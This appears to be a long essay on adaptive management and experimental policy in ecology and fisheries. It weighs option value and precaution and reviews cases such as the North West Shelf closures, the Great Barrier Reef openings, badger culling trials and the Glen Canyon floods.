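There are few estimates from real decisions of option value, the value of being able to learn more before deciding, and they differ widely. According to the OECD, Bulte and colleagues found that option value justified conserving more forest in Costa Rica, but mattered much less than factors such as how they valued the forest's benefits to other countries. Corrigan and colleagues surveyed 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa. The responses implied that people would want compensation for giving up a year in which to learn more, equal to over 75% of what they would pay for the cleanup.

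Irreversible actions can still be justified. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy would generally restrict such actions to some extent, but they also wrote that irreversibility merely reduces the benefits, which a planner then weighs against the costs as usual.

Their argument also assumes that information will arrive whether or not anyone develops the land. Managers who favour probing usually believe that they have to act to get it. In the original ten-lake example, the agency learned about the new policy only by using it, so an agency that waited ten years would know no more about it. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this dependent learning and agree that it strengthens the case for some development. Off the California coast, for instance, an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and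 Hanemann think dependent learning is unusual for environmental questions, because biologists can study a plant's medicinal properties without anyone clearing its habitat.

So before probing, a manager should ask whether there is another way to get the information. On the Fraser, biologists at the Canadian fisheries department proposed changing the number of spawners at just one or a few sites, which would have affected the fishery much less, but Walters thought such a pilot would be misleading. The manager should also ask how much of the action is needed to get the information. If a company can learn most of what it wants to know from one well, the argument supports drilling one well, not developing a whole oil field. If only a very large experiment would be informative, as in many of Walters's examples, the manager has to risk much more for the same knowledge.

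### Experimenting on the only one there is

The Florida Everglades have no matching wetland that managers could leave untreated for comparison, but Walters thinks people make too much of this. Measuring the effect of any treatment, he argues, requires estimating what would have happened without it. An untreated lake provides one estimate, and the treated lake's behaviour before the treatment provides another, but either could be wrong. Walters sees no general reason to trust comparisons between places more than comparisons over time, unless scientists can choose at random which of many areas to treat.

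For the Columbia River, he suggested alternating between high and normal spring flows in two-year blocks. Engineers had been releasing extra water to help young salmon reach the sea, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity, and its effects were hard to separate from those of changes in the ocean, the hatcheries and the habitat. Alternating the flows would have reduced the cost and made the effects of the extra water easier to identify.

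Walters's reply deals well with the problem of evidence, at least if the effects of each treatment appear and fade quickly, but a unique system still has no replacement. An agency with ten separate lakes can lose one and apply what it has learned to the other nine. If an agency ruins its only lake, it may learn exactly what went wrong but have nowhere to use the knowledge. The chance of permanent damage therefore needs to be much lower for a unique system, even when a comparison over time would give a clear answer.

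### Answers that come too late

Holly Doremus, a law professor at Berkeley, argues that policymakers have become too enthusiastic about adaptive management. In *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem*, she asks why managers who know so little that they need the approach should expect to learn fast enough to correct their mistakes. Scientists working on the Chesapeake Bay thought it would take at least nine years to recognise how changes in farming affected the water. In the Gulf of Mexico, which receives farm runoff from the whole Mississippi basin, it could take decades.

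For Doremus, adaptive management makes sense only under three conditions:

- managers lack information that matters to their choices;
- they have a good prospect of getting it in time to use it;
- they can change their decision when they do.

Almost every natural system meets the first condition, and the second is usually the hardest to meet. An irreversible decision fails the third, but managers who face many similar decisions can still apply what they learn from one to the next. For example, an official who lets a developer fill in a wetland can't get the wetland back, but can use the result to decide on the next developer's application.

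Even if all three conditions hold, Doremus wants managers to estimate roughly whether the benefits of learning outweigh the drawbacks before they begin. Monitoring is expensive, agencies have to commit staff and money for years, and decisions that are always provisional can prolong political fights. For very valuable resources or very contentious choices, she suggests that outside experts review the estimate. She accepts that the estimate cannot be precise, but says that managers often skip it altogether and that some use adaptive management to put off decisions they would rather avoid.

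Managers of the Pacific halibut fishery were right not to run an experiment that could have harmed the stock. Scientists had argued for decades about whether fishing or the environment was the main cause of large swings in the number of young halibut joining the stock. In 1990 Ana Parma and Richard Deriso compared several experimental harvesting policies that might settle the question. The critical test was to keep fishing hard while the stock was declining, which would have made the decline worse if fishing was to blame. Walters, who usually favours bold experiments, called this one very costly and risky, and cited it as an example of an unacceptable test.

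The test would also have failed because all the explanations it was meant to compare were wrong, which nobody knew at the time. Parma and colleagues looked back about ten years after the original analysis. The climate of the north-east Pacific had apparently shifted around 1976, and the number of young halibut had increased markedly, but this was not yet visible in the fishery statistics when scientists drew up their hypotheses. Later data contradicted every scenario they had thought plausible: the apparent cycle in young halibut broke down, and large stocks no longer seemed to reduce the number of young. Managers learned this by waiting, without the large sacrifices the test would have required.

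The halibut case shows that a slow experiment can fail even if managers carry it out perfectly, because the system may change before they can use the result. Some experiments in a changing system do produce useful results, though a lucky outcome doesn't prove that the decision was sound. Walters observes that slow experiments also seldom look worthwhile at discount rates of 3% or more. He replies that people already accept restraint for the sake of future generations when they create parks or protect slow-growing forests, and that they should be willing to invest in knowledge for the same reason. That is a good answer to heavy discounting, but it doesn't help if the knowledge will be out of date when those generations receive it.

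### What precaution requires

People who oppose an experiment often appeal to the precautionary principle, but its versions differ greatly in strength. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the essay *Precautions & nature*, governments agreed on a weak version, under which "lack of full scientific certainty" is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment from threats of serious or irreversible damage. This removes one argument for doing nothing, but it doesn't require anyone to prove that an action is safe before taking it, and it doesn't prohibit experiments. Someone who wanted to test a new protective measure could even cite it.

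Parma and colleagues describe a stronger version, under which managers should not intervene in an ecosystem unless they are reasonably sure that they will cause no significant long-term damage. This appears to rule out probing, since managers probe because they are unsure. The researchers reply that nobody can predict the consequences of many large interventions, so managers have to start with conservative experiments, each with an acceptably low risk of lasting damage even under the worst plausible scenario. They also claim that precaution forces people to become adaptive managers. This goes too far, because sometimes every experiment large enough to be informative fails the worst-case test, leaving managers with nothing to try.

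Doremus suggests a safeguard taken from medical trials. Before starting, managers would simulate the experiment under each competing hypothesis, decide how much harm they would accept, and plan to stop if the harm exceeds that level. This rule works well if harm appears early and ends when the treatment does. It would be of little use in the trout example, because the disease might spread to several lakes before anyone noticed a sick fish.

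In its strictest form, the principle requires managers to choose the lowest-risk option whenever the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. They would have to reject the trout however small q was and however large the possible gain. They also couldn't apply the rule until someone had worked out which option had the lowest risk. The OECD's chapter makes a similar point about climate policy. A government that waits for better science may avoid spending money it can't recover, but it may also allow warming it can't reverse.

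### When the baseline is also dangerous

In his main reply to the case for caution, Walters argues that the baseline policy often provides very uncertain protection, so people should compare its risks with those of the experiment instead of treating it as safe. Managers often want to experiment because they have no obviously good policy. Parma and colleagues add that delay is also a decision. A much larger fire may start by itself while an agency studies whether to do a controlled burn in an overgrown forest, and a species may die out while biologists debate whether to breed it in captivity.

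He makes the same argument about money. The owners of the Hudson plants might object to spending several million dollars a year on an experiment. But if there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would force them to build $1 billion cooling towers, their existing policy already had an expected cost of $100 million.

The lakes show how much the comparison can matter. Suppose that under the baseline there is a chance b of a permanent loss as large as the one the trout disease would cause, and that the agency can escape this danger if the new policy works. If q is now the extra risk from a failed trial, the agency should go ahead if

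q < [(1 − p) / p] · (G / L + b)

At even odds, this adds the baseline risk, b, to the earlier limit. With a baseline risk of 1% and a possible loss of 5 a year, the limit rises only from 40% to 41%. With a possible loss of 1,000 a year, it rises from 0.2% to 1.2%, six times as high. When the possible loss is very large, the ordinary gain of 2.0 a year has almost no influence on the decision, which depends mainly on whether the trial would remove more danger than it adds.

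Walters's reply is therefore strongest when a disaster is possible either way, but it depends on b, which may be close to zero. Doremus also argues that doing nothing can be reasonable when the question is whether to allow some new harm, but not when people believe the existing situation is already causing harm. The halibut managers could reduce fishing during a decline. Whatever that policy's faults, it was hard to argue that it endangered the stock more than heavy fishing would have.

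The reply also fails if a successful trial wouldn't make anyone safer. A dangerous baseline justifies a risky experiment only if the result could lead managers to adopt a less dangerous policy in time. Otherwise, the experiment adds its own risk without reducing the existing one. And if researchers can get the same information safely in some other way, the dangerous baseline is a reason to do that quickly rather than run the risky experiment.

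Often nobody knows either risk well, but there is usually more evidence about the baseline, so the two should not be treated as about equal. If a stock has survived fifty years under the same policy, the yearly chance of collapse is probably below about 6%, whereas an untried policy has no record. This advantage disappears if the danger builds up slowly. For example, a forest that has gone fifty years without a fire may be safe, but it may also have been accumulating fuel the whole time.

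Managers can sometimes avoid much of this difficulty by choosing the direction of the experiment. On the Fraser, the proposed test was to catch fewer fish, so fishermen would have borne most of the cost and the salmon faced comparatively little danger. The halibut test required more fishing at the worst possible time. Both experiments were large and expensive, but managers could have ended the Fraser one by letting people fish again if it had gone badly.

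## Where did deliberate probing help?

Australian managers ran a large experiment on the North West Shelf by closing fishing grounds to trawlers, and another on the Great Barrier Reef by opening protected reefs to fishing. Managers learned things from both experiments that they had not learned from years of steady management, but the reef experiment put more fish at risk.

### How trawling changed the shelf

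The North West Shelf is a stretch of shallow tropical sea off Western Australia, where more than 600 species of fish live near the bottom. Japanese trawlers worked there from 1959 to 1963, and a Taiwanese fleet arrived in 1972. The Taiwanese boats fished in pairs, towing one large net between them. Their trawling peaked at about 80,000 hours in 1974 and later fell by more than half. In 1979 Australia declared a fishing zone out to 200 nautical miles, which included the shelf, and let the fleet stay in return for fees.

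In *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery* (1991), Sainsbury of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared nine research surveys made between 1962 and 1983. Emperors and snappers made up 40–60% of the fish by weight in the early surveys, but about 10% by 1983. Threadfin bream and lizardfish rose from about 10% to about 25%, while the total weight of fish stayed much the same.

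The change made little difference to the Taiwanese fleet, because emperors, snappers and bream sold for similar prices in Taiwan. It mattered a great deal to Australian fishermen, who had begun setting baited traps for emperors and snappers in 1984 and could not make money from bream. They could trap only in small areas that the trawlers had barely touched, and caught 300–500 tonnes a year.

The seabed had changed as well. Trawl nets brought up much less sponge in 1979 than in 1963. In 1983 researchers mounted a camera on a trawl net and took about 80 photographs on each of 108 tows. Emperors appeared in 2.1% of the photographs that showed large sponges, corals or similar animals, but in only 0.3% of the others. Bream showed the opposite preference, appearing in 2.2% of the photographs with these animals and 4.7% of those without. The real preferences may have been stronger, since a moving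 net drives fish out of their usual habitat.

### Four explanations for one record

The surveys and catch records were consistent with at least four explanations, and Sainsbury built a simple model of each:

- **Separate responses.** Emperors and snappers reproduced too slowly to withstand trawling. Bream and lizardfish multiplied, perhaps because the trawlers removed old fish that ate the young of their own species.
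- **Release.** Emperors and snappers had kept down the numbers of bream and lizardfish, which increased once the trawlers had removed them.
- **Suppression.** Bream and lizardfish increased for their own reasons and then kept down the numbers of emperors and snappers.
- **Habitat.** Trawls removed the sponges and corals among which emperors and snappers live, and left open sand that suited bream and lizardfish.

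The photographs made the habitat explanation plausible but did not prove it, because a fish can prefer to live among sponges without depending on them. He therefore gave all four explanations the same probability.

They had different consequences for a trap fishery, because traps leave the sponges in place. The table below gives the fishery's value in millions of Australian dollars, with future income discounted at 5% a year. Ranges appear where two versions of the model fitted the data about equally well but gave different results.

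| Explanation | Trapping about 20% of the stock each year | Trapping about 60% each year |
|---|---|---|
| Separate responses | 57.3 | 26.7 |
| Release | 57.3 | 26.7 |
| Suppression | 54.1–84.6 | 29.1–32.9 |
| Habitat | 71.2–73.8 | 137.1–148.7 |

If the habitat explanation was true, heavy trapping would be worth about twice as much as moderate trapping. Under any of the other three, heavy trapping would remove emperors and snappers faster than they could replace themselves, and moderate trapping was the best option he considered. Managers therefore needed to know only whether the habitat explanation was true, and had no reason to spend money telling the other three apart.

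They were also close to the point where the answer would change their decision. Without further evidence, moderate trapping was the better choice as long as the habitat explanation had less than about a one-in-three chance of being right. If all the explanations were equally likely, it had a one-in-four chance.

### What it was worth to find out

Managers also did not know whether a trap fishery could grow in such a remote region, even if the fish returned. Australian boats had never tried to fish the shelf before the foreign fleets came, and trial trawling by Australians had lost money. Sainsbury put the chance of success at 50%. If the fishery did not grow, it would keep catching 300 tonnes a year, worth A$6.85 million in total.

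He then compared several strategies by simulating the fish, the surveys and the manager's eventual decision:

| Strategy | Expected value (A$ millions) |
|---|---|
| Continue trawling indefinitely | 9.96 |
| Switch to moderate trapping at once | 35.4 |
| Continue trawling for five years with annual surveys, then choose | 35.6 |
| Stop trawling on the whole shelf for five years to learn, then choose | 37.4 |
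| Stop trawling on half the shelf for five years to learn, then choose | 40.6 |
| Know the truth from the start | 45.8 |

The status quo was worth so little because Australia earned only about A$0.5 million a year in fees from the foreign fleet. Moderate trapping would be worth about A$64 million on average if the fishery could grow and A$6.85 million if it could not. The mean of the two is about A$35.4 million.

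Perfect knowledge would have added another A$10.4 million. The A$45.8 million figure seems to include the value of knowing whether the trap fishery could grow. Without that knowledge, the same inputs give about A$44.3 million.

Splitting the shelf captured half of the possible gain. Managers would ban fishing in the experimental half for two years, then allow moderate trapping for three. Trawlers would keep working in the other half and paying for access. A survey of both halves, costing A$0.3 million a year, would show how the fish responded. After the five years, managers would choose whichever policy looked best.

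The experiment was most valuable at an intermediate length. With only two years of learning, its value fell to 35.9, because the surveys were noisy and often pointed to the wrong explanation. With twenty years it was 38.6 at best, because the extra certainty didn't make up for the value lost in gaining it. These results also depended on the convenient assumption that the two halves were isolated from each other and would respond the same way.

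Continuing to trawl for five years and surveying the results was worth only A$0.2 million more than switching to traps at once. All four models already fitted the record under trawling, so, as on the Fraser, managers would learn little from more of the same. The habitat explanation differs most clearly from the others in predicting that, once trawling stops, the sponges grow back and the emperors and snappers return in large numbers. Managers could not test that prediction by surveying a shelf that was still full of trawlers. While the fish that a trap fishery needed were scarce, they also could not find out whether one would grow.

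Delay also reduced the strategy's value. After five more years of trawling, it would have been worth only A$36.7 million, even if surveys could identify the right model with certainty. After twenty years, it would have been worth about A$21 million, with or without that certainty.

### The closures and what followed

The state government of Western Australia saw merit in the proposal, but federal officials at first found the status quo acceptable. The two governments then together closed part of the shelf to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another part in 1987. A third part stayed open, so scientists had three areas with different trawling histories, as in a staggered rollout.

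Managers never formally adopted the experiment as their policy. Sainsbury wrote that his analysis strongly influenced them, and the 1987 arrangement closely resembled one that had performed well in that analysis, but the managers also had other reasons for the closures.

Fish became more abundant in the closed areas, and in 1988 Australian trawlers began fishing there. Nobody had planned for this in 1985, and it could have ruined the comparison. Managers restricted these trawlers to the eastern part of the shelf to keep some ground untrawled for recovery and for traps. The original analysis also helped them here, because it had shown the benefit of keeping traps and trawls apart.

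Researchers who analysed the years from 1986 to 1991 reported in 1997 that the seabed and fish stocks had improved, but they could not tell how far the recovery would go. In 2017 a CSIRO team returned to trawl and photograph 100 sites, using the same type of net as the mid-1990s surveys. Keesing, Althaus and colleagues (2021), in *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities*, found about as much sponge as a Japanese research ship had caught nearby in 1963. Catches in 1995–97 had been lower than in either 1963 or 2017, so the seabed took much longer to recover than the five years that looked best in the original analysis.

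Their simulations of all trawling since 1959 gave similar results. They suggested that the fleets had reduced seabed life across the region by 5% to 35%, depending on the type of animal and the assumptions, and that seabed life had returned to within a few per cent of its original level by 2017. If the true figure was near 5%, loss of habitat alone could hardly explain why emperors and snappers had declined so much. But damage on the main trawling grounds could have been much heavier than the regional average.

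The results for fish were less clear. Many species had increased, especially those that live among sponges and corals, as the habitat explanation predicts. But a closure stops trawlers from catching fish as well as from damaging the seabed, so some of the increase would have occurred even if the fish did not need sponges.

Some of the local changes also contradicted what the researchers expected from the history of trawling:

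- In Area 1 of the present trawl fishery, fish increased significantly even though trawling remained relatively heavy.
- In Area 3, which is closed to trawling, there was no significant increase.
- Near Barrow Island, almost every group of fish declined, even though most of the area lies in a marine park that has been closed to trawling since 1993.

Keesing and colleagues think that Area 1 has more of the hard seabed that sponges grow on, and that Area 3 may never have supported many sponges. The older photographs fit this poorly. Between 1982 and 1997, sponges made up more than 10% of the visible seabed life at 12 of 22 sites in Area 3. In 2017, they made up more than 5% at only one of eight. But the sites were different, and more of the older ones had coarse sand. A separate video survey in 2010 found more of some valuable species in Area 3 than in other parts of the fishery. The team has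 no explanation for the decline near Barrow Island.

The closures did more to answer the practical question of whether the seabed and the fish could recover than the scientific question of the cause. The A$40.6 million was a forecast, and nobody has shown that Australia earned it. Still, if managers had kept the whole shelf open, they would have had no untrawled areas for comparison and would have given up any recovery in the areas they closed.

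### Why the shelf was a good place to experiment

Sainsbury called the shelf an unusual case and listed the features that favoured an experiment:

- there was great uncertainty about how the fish community worked, so nobody could confidently choose a policy;
- few scientists were studying it, so ordinary research was unlikely to settle the matter;
- the fish had fairly short lives and would respond quickly;
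- managers could control the fishing closely;
- the existing fishery was worth relatively little;
- the existing fleet could fish elsewhere;
- the alternative fishery was worth much more.

Several of these features made the experiment cheap. Even if the closures achieved nothing, Australia would lose at most about A$0.5 million a year in fees, plus the cost of the surveys. The people who lost access were foreign crews who could fish elsewhere, whereas a closure on the Fraser would have taken income from local fishermen. If the closures had threatened an expensive domestic fleet, they might not have been worth trying, however uncertain the science was.

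He doubted that closures on this scale would be feasible in most fisheries, and thought that closures of more than a few years might be hard to justify even on the shelf. He saw more promise in routine changes to net mesh sizes, catch quotas and fishing seasons, many of which managers could introduce in a way that tests whether they work. For example, a larger mesh is supposed to let young fish escape, but research had found that many fish die after passing through a net. Governments had widely regulated mesh sizes without testing whether the rules improved the fishery. Such a test requires little extra effort because the managers have already decided to change something.

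The experiment also added protection, an advantage the list leaves out. Its areas had less trawling than before, so no one had to damage the shelf further to find out whether the damage mattered. Managers could have let the trawlers back in if the closures had proved pointless. The trapping carried some risk, but the plan began with two years of no fishing and then tried the moderate level, which was also the best immediate policy under three of the four explanations.

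### Opening closed reefs

Managers of the Great Barrier Reef wanted to know whether existing fishing closures were working. The marine park authority had closed some reefs to fishing in the 1980s, but it had no data from before the closures for most of them. Later surveys found more and larger fish on many closed reefs than on open ones. The closures might not have caused this difference, because authorities often close places that few people fish or that were already unusually rich.

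The authority had commissioned Walters and Sainsbury to find a better method, and they reported their recommendations in *Design of a Large Scale Experiment for Measuring Effects of Fishing* (1990). They rejected further comparisons of existing reefs because fishing varies with latitude and distance from shore, as do many other things that affect fish. They also rejected detailed studies of each ecological process because the reef is too complex and another effect could cancel out the one measured in a small study. Instead, they recommended an experiment lasting at least ten years on eight or more clusters of reefs, costing between A$0.71 million and A$2.1 million a year.

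They set a demanding standard for the experiment's statistical power, requiring at least a 90% chance of detecting the effect if fishing halved the number of fish. They also warned that the experiment could fail if fish moved freely between reefs. Learning that fish did so would still have been useful, because it would have meant that closing single reefs would not protect them.

The eventual experiment was smaller and dealt only with line fishing, mainly for coral trout and red throat emperor. Mapstone, Davies and colleagues (2004), in *The Effects of Line Fishing on the Great Barrier Reef*, describe 24 reefs in four clusters, spread over about half the length of the Great Barrier Reef. Each cluster had six reefs:

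| Number of reefs | Status before the experiment | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Closed for 10–12 years | Kept closed throughout |
| 2 | Closed for 10–12 years | Opened for one year, one in 1997 and the other in 1999, then closed again |
| 2 | Open | Fished harder for one year, one from 1997 and the other from 1999, then closed for five years |

Divers counted the fish on every reef each year from 1995, and a hired crew caught fish there using a standard method. This gave two years of data before the first reefs opened.

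Some conservation groups objected to opening protected reefs in a World Heritage Area, and some fishermen objected to closing open ones. Other conservation groups and the main fishing organisations supported the plan. The park authority had no power to make the changes itself, so the Australian Parliament amended the zoning plans in November 1996. After the first round, an international panel reviewed the experiment and recommended that it continue.

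The staggered timing was useful almost at once. The first reefs opened in March 1997, just as a tropical cyclone about 1,000 kilometres across reached the coast and a strong El Niño began. Catch rates changed over a wide area, including on reefs that had stayed closed. If every reef had opened that month, with none left closed for comparison, researchers could easily have blamed fishing for the effects of the weather. They postponed the second round from 1998 to 1999, partly for this reason.

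In the three southern clusters, fishing reduced coral trout on the newly opened reefs. Within a year, catch rates there had fallen to about the level on reefs that had always been open. Mapstone and colleagues concluded that the closures had protected the fish. Catch rates began to rise in the first year after these reefs closed again, but researchers had results only up to 2000 and could not yet say whether the populations would recover fully.

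Opening the reefs around Lizard Island, in the north, had almost no effect. Few boats fished there, and in the first two weeks of the 1997 opening they caught 12 kilograms of coral trout, compared with about 2,600 kilograms in the southernmost cluster. The researchers thought light fishing was probably the main reason open and closed reefs there looked alike. Someone who studied only Lizard Island might have concluded that closures did not work, when there was little fishing for them to prevent.

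The attempt to increase fishing on open reefs mostly failed because fishermen were unwilling to spend extra time on reefs with fewer fish just to improve the data. The researchers had considered paying them, but it would have cost too much, and fishing organisations doubted that paid crews would behave like ordinary ones. The researchers therefore learned much less about heavier fishing than they had hoped. They also found no consistent effect on the small fish that coral trout eat, perhaps because such effects take longer to appear.

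### Adding protection and removing it

The two experiments carried different risks because one added protection and the other removed it. On the shelf, the main loss from a mistaken closure would have been money. On the reef, the researchers expected the openings to reduce the number of fish, and they could learn something only if that happened. A lab that gives a random group of users an extra safeguard takes a risk like that of the shelf closures, while a lab that loosens a safeguard takes a risk like that of the reef openings.

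Removing protection has the clear advantage of showing effects sooner than adding it. Walters and Sainsbury expected the effects of opening a reef to appear within days, but thought populations could take several years to rebuild after a closure. The results supported this. One year was enough to show that fishing depleted the opened reefs, while the reefs closed in 1998 and 2000 were still at an early stage of recovery when the researchers reported. On the shelf, sponges had not fully recovered after a decade.

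But the reef's managers could have learned much of what they wanted to know without opening any closed reefs to fishing. The experiment also closed eight open reefs, and a steady increase in fish there, but not on nearby reefs, would be good evidence that closures work. Relying on closures alone would have taken longer, and disappointing results would have been harder to interpret, because slow breeding or illegal fishing could also explain them. Whether the extra speed was worth the damage depends on how soon managers needed the answer. The authority was already preparing to close much more of the reef, so it had a use for an early result.

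The researchers also limited the harm. They opened eight of the system's thousands of reefs, each for one year, and Parliament had agreed to the changes in advance. Two protected reefs in each cluster stayed closed throughout. Outside experts reviewed the first openings before the second openings began.

### Caribou and the limits of replication

Comparing several treated populations with untreated ones does not settle a question if the two groups also differed in other ways. In western Canada, wildlife managers have tried to save declining herds of woodland caribou by killing wolves, reducing the number of moose the wolves feed on, moving caribou between herds, and keeping pregnant females in guarded pens until their calves are stronger. *Saving endangered species using adaptive management* (Serrouya et al., 2019) compared treated herds with untreated ones and reported that herds grew fastest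 where managers combined treatments.

Harding and colleagues (2020) re-analysed the data and found no statistical support for killing wolves or penning females. They argued that differences between types of caribou herd explained the trends better than the treatments did. If herds of one type were more likely to receive a treatment and also more likely to grow without it, the treatment would look effective even if it did nothing. Random assignment would make this less likely, but with only a few herds it could still happen by chance. Managers may also refuse to leave a herd untreated when it is about to disappear.

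The caribou case also complicates the distinction between adding and removing protection, because managers killed wolves to protect caribou. If Harding and colleagues are right, killing the wolves had no demonstrated benefit for the caribou.

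## Where did deliberate probing do harm?

Canadian managers killed wolves to protect some caribou herds but did not choose those herds at random, so scientists could still dispute whether the killing had helped. In England, the government used a randomised trial to test whether killing badgers would protect cattle from tuberculosis. The trial's early results suggested that one of the two culling methods was making the disease worse.

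### Culling badgers

Bovine tuberculosis spreads among cattle and between cattle and badgers, a protected species. The disease costs English taxpayers about £100 million a year and farmers perhaps another £75 million. The government began killing badgers to control it in the 1970s, at first by gassing their burrows with hydrogen cyanide. *Wild Animal Tuberculosis* describes a series of official reports that never resolved how the evidence should inform policy. In 1997 a review chaired by John Krebs recommended a large experiment.

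The Randomised Badger Culling Trial ran from 1998 to 2005. Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025), in *Bovine TB strategy review update*, the latest official review of the evidence, describe ten matched sets of three areas, known as triplets. Within each triplet, the organisers assigned the areas at random to three arms:

- **Proactive culling:** teams repeatedly killed badgers across the whole area, over about four years.
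- **Reactive culling:** teams killed badgers on and around a farm only after its cattle had become infected.
- **Control:** teams killed no badgers.

Early results suggested that herds in the reactive areas had more outbreaks than herds in the control areas, so the government suspended reactive culling. *Impact of localized badger culling on tuberculosis incidence in British cattle* (Donnelly, Woodroffe and colleagues, December 2003) reported that localised culling failed to control the disease and seemed to increase it. Some researchers questioned this reading of the data. *Localized reactive badger culling increases risk of bovine tuberculosis in nearby cattle* (Vial and Donnelly) later found further evidence of harm in a study of 1,208 herds. Suspending reactive culling protected other herds but left less data, and experiments that stop because of an alarming early result tend to overstate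 the effect.

*‘Big science’ in the field*, a history of the trial, reports that proactive culling made the disease 19% less common among cattle inside the culled areas but 29% more common among those in the surrounding areas. The increase occurred within about two kilometres of the boundary, mostly in the first two years.

### How a cull could spread disease

Badgers live in social groups that keep to their own territories. The usual explanation for the increase is that a cull breaks up these groups, so the survivors range more widely, meet more badgers and cattle, and spread the infection. Researchers call this perturbation.

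Riordan, Delahay and colleagues (2011), in *Culling-Induced Changes in Badger (Meles meles) Behaviour, Social Organisation and the Epidemiology*, tested the idea in two of the trial areas. Culling teams had removed only 34–43% of the badgers from the groups they targeted, so many survivors could have moved. Tuberculosis then became more common in neighbouring groups, particularly among cubs. This fits the explanation, but Ham, Donnelly and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of culling on individual badger Meles meles behaviour*, wrote that such changes in ranging were still not well documented for individual animals, so they tracked badgers with GPS collars.

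If the explanation is right, the size of a cull matters a great deal, because a small area has a long boundary for its size. A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose that culled areas are circular, that herds are spread evenly, and that every cull reduces outbreaks by 19% inside and raises them by 29% in a two-kilometre belt around it:

| Culled area (km²) | Area of the belt (km²) | Net change in outbreaks across both |
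|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35 | +18% |
| 100 | 83 | +3% |
| 150 | 99 | about 0 |
| 300 | 135 | −4% |
| 1,000 | 237 | −10% |

The real balance was probably better than this, because the harm outside the culled areas faded while the benefit inside them lasted for two or three years after the culling ended. The trial's scientists concluded that proactive culling had a small positive effect overall. But the calculation suggests why killing badgers around single farms could do harm even if killing them across a whole district did some good. A pilot study on a few farms would have led to the wrong conclusion about a large cull.

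The results from the belt also show how interference, where one group's treatment affects another group's results, can distort an experiment. If the organisers had used herds just outside the culled areas as controls, they would have compared an outbreak rate of 0.81 inside those areas with 1.29 just outside, when the rate without any culling was 1.00. Culling would have appeared to prevent 37% of outbreaks, about twice the real figure, because the extra outbreaks it caused in neighbouring herds would have raised the rate used for comparison.

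### Was the trial worth its harm?

The harm was partly foreseeable. *Positive and negative effects of widespread badger culling* (2006) describes the mixed results as biologically consistent with previous studies. Anyone who knew that badgers defend territories could have wondered what the survivors would do. But it was also reasonable to predict that fewer badgers would mean less disease, and government policy was based on that prediction.

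The trial contained the harm fairly well because every triplet had a control area, so the organisers could recognise the problem while the trial was still running, and stop. *The Effect of Badger Culling on Breakdown Prolongation and Recurrence* (Karolemeas, Donnelly and colleagues, 2012) found that outbreaks in reactive areas were more likely to last at least 240 days during culling, but that this effect did not persist afterwards. Farmers had still lost cattle in the meantime.

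Reactive culling resembled what the government had been doing for years, so evidence against it was immediately useful. The rest of the trial is harder to judge because scientists disagree about what it found. The trial cost about £49 million, according to *Absence of effects of widespread badger culling on tuberculosis in cattle* (Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues, 2024).

### Thirty areas and several answers

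Torgerson and colleagues re-analysed the data and found no effect of proactive culling on cattle. Much of the disagreement is about how to adjust for the number of herds in each area.

Suppose an area without culling has 80 herds and 40 outbreaks, and its matched culled area has 100 herds and 40 outbreaks. If outbreaks are proportional to the number of herds, the culled area would have had 50 without culling, so culling prevented 20% of them. If outbreaks rise only with the square root of the number of herds, it would have had about 45, and culling prevented 11%. If the number of herds makes no difference, culling prevented none. The original researchers estimated this relationship from the trial's data, while Torgerson and colleagues assumed it was proportional. With only ten triplets, such choices can determine whether an effect looks convincing.

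In *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling* (2024), Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly defended the original result, which two of them had helped produce. Their better-fitting models gave a probability between 91.2% and 99.5% that culling reduced outbreaks inside the culled areas. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues found a consistently high probability that culling increased outbreaks in neighbouring areas during the trial. In *Randomised Badger Culling Trial* (2025), Torgerson and colleagues replied that the models that scored best for fit, after a penalty for complexity, gave no support for an effect.

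Godfray and colleagues agreed with Torgerson's group that it was more natural to analyse the rate of outbreaks than their number, but thought the group had then used the wrong kind of model. Their own analysis, which an independent referee checked, put the reduction inside the culled areas at 17% (95% confidence interval 3% to 30%), compared with the original estimate of 19% (6% to 29%). They concluded that the trial provides weaker evidence for culling than its first analyses suggested. Donnelly had served on the panel for its 2018 report but asked to stand down from the update.

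The argument continued after the review. *Bovine tuberculosis; badgers finally in the clear*, an article in British Wildlife, maintains that the science behind culling contained basic statistical errors. The panel's position seems the most reasonable, since a small benefit inside the culled areas is likely but far from certain. People who reject the benefit should also be careful about citing the harm to neighbours, because both estimates depend on the same ten triplets.

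The trial also produced unplanned evidence. Scientists later sequenced 1,442 samples of the bacterium from cattle and badgers in the trial areas. They inferred that badgers infected cattle about twice as often as cattle infected badgers, though most transmission occurred within each species. This may be better evidence than the outbreak counts on whether badgers infect cattle at all.

### Floods in the Grand Canyon

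Glen Canyon Dam, on the Colorado River upstream of the Grand Canyon, traps most of the sand that once built the canyon's sandbars and beaches, and releases clear water. In 1996, 2004 and 2008 the Department of the Interior released artificial floods to test whether flooding could restore some of what the river had lost.

The 2008 flood began in March and lasted about 60 hours. Its peak flow was roughly three times as high as those just before it. According to the U.S. Geological Survey's *2008 High-Flow Experiment at Glen Canyon Dam Benefits Colorado River Resources* (2010), scientists wanted to know whether high flows could rebuild sandbars and create habitat near the shore for the humpback chub, an endangered native fish. They also hoped to benefit other things people valued in the canyon, including rainbow trout.

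Sandbars and camping areas grew, and so did the number of sheltered backwaters where young native fish were thought to live. Six months later, the river's ordinary fluctuations had washed away most of the new sand. The increase in trout lasted longer. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Glen Canyon Dam High-Flow Experiments Provide Insights for Future Flow Management* reports that their numbers rose eight-fold in 2008. People had introduced trout in the 1960s, and they supported a popular sport fishery just below the dam. Some of them moved downstream into the area with the largest population of humpback chub. Trout eat young chub and may compete with them for food.

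The three floods did not measurably benefit young or adult chub. The department did not report that the trout had reduced chub numbers, so harm to the chub was a serious risk but was not proven. But the Grand Canyon population was one of only six left in the United States, according to EARTH Magazine, and managers had no spare population to replace it.

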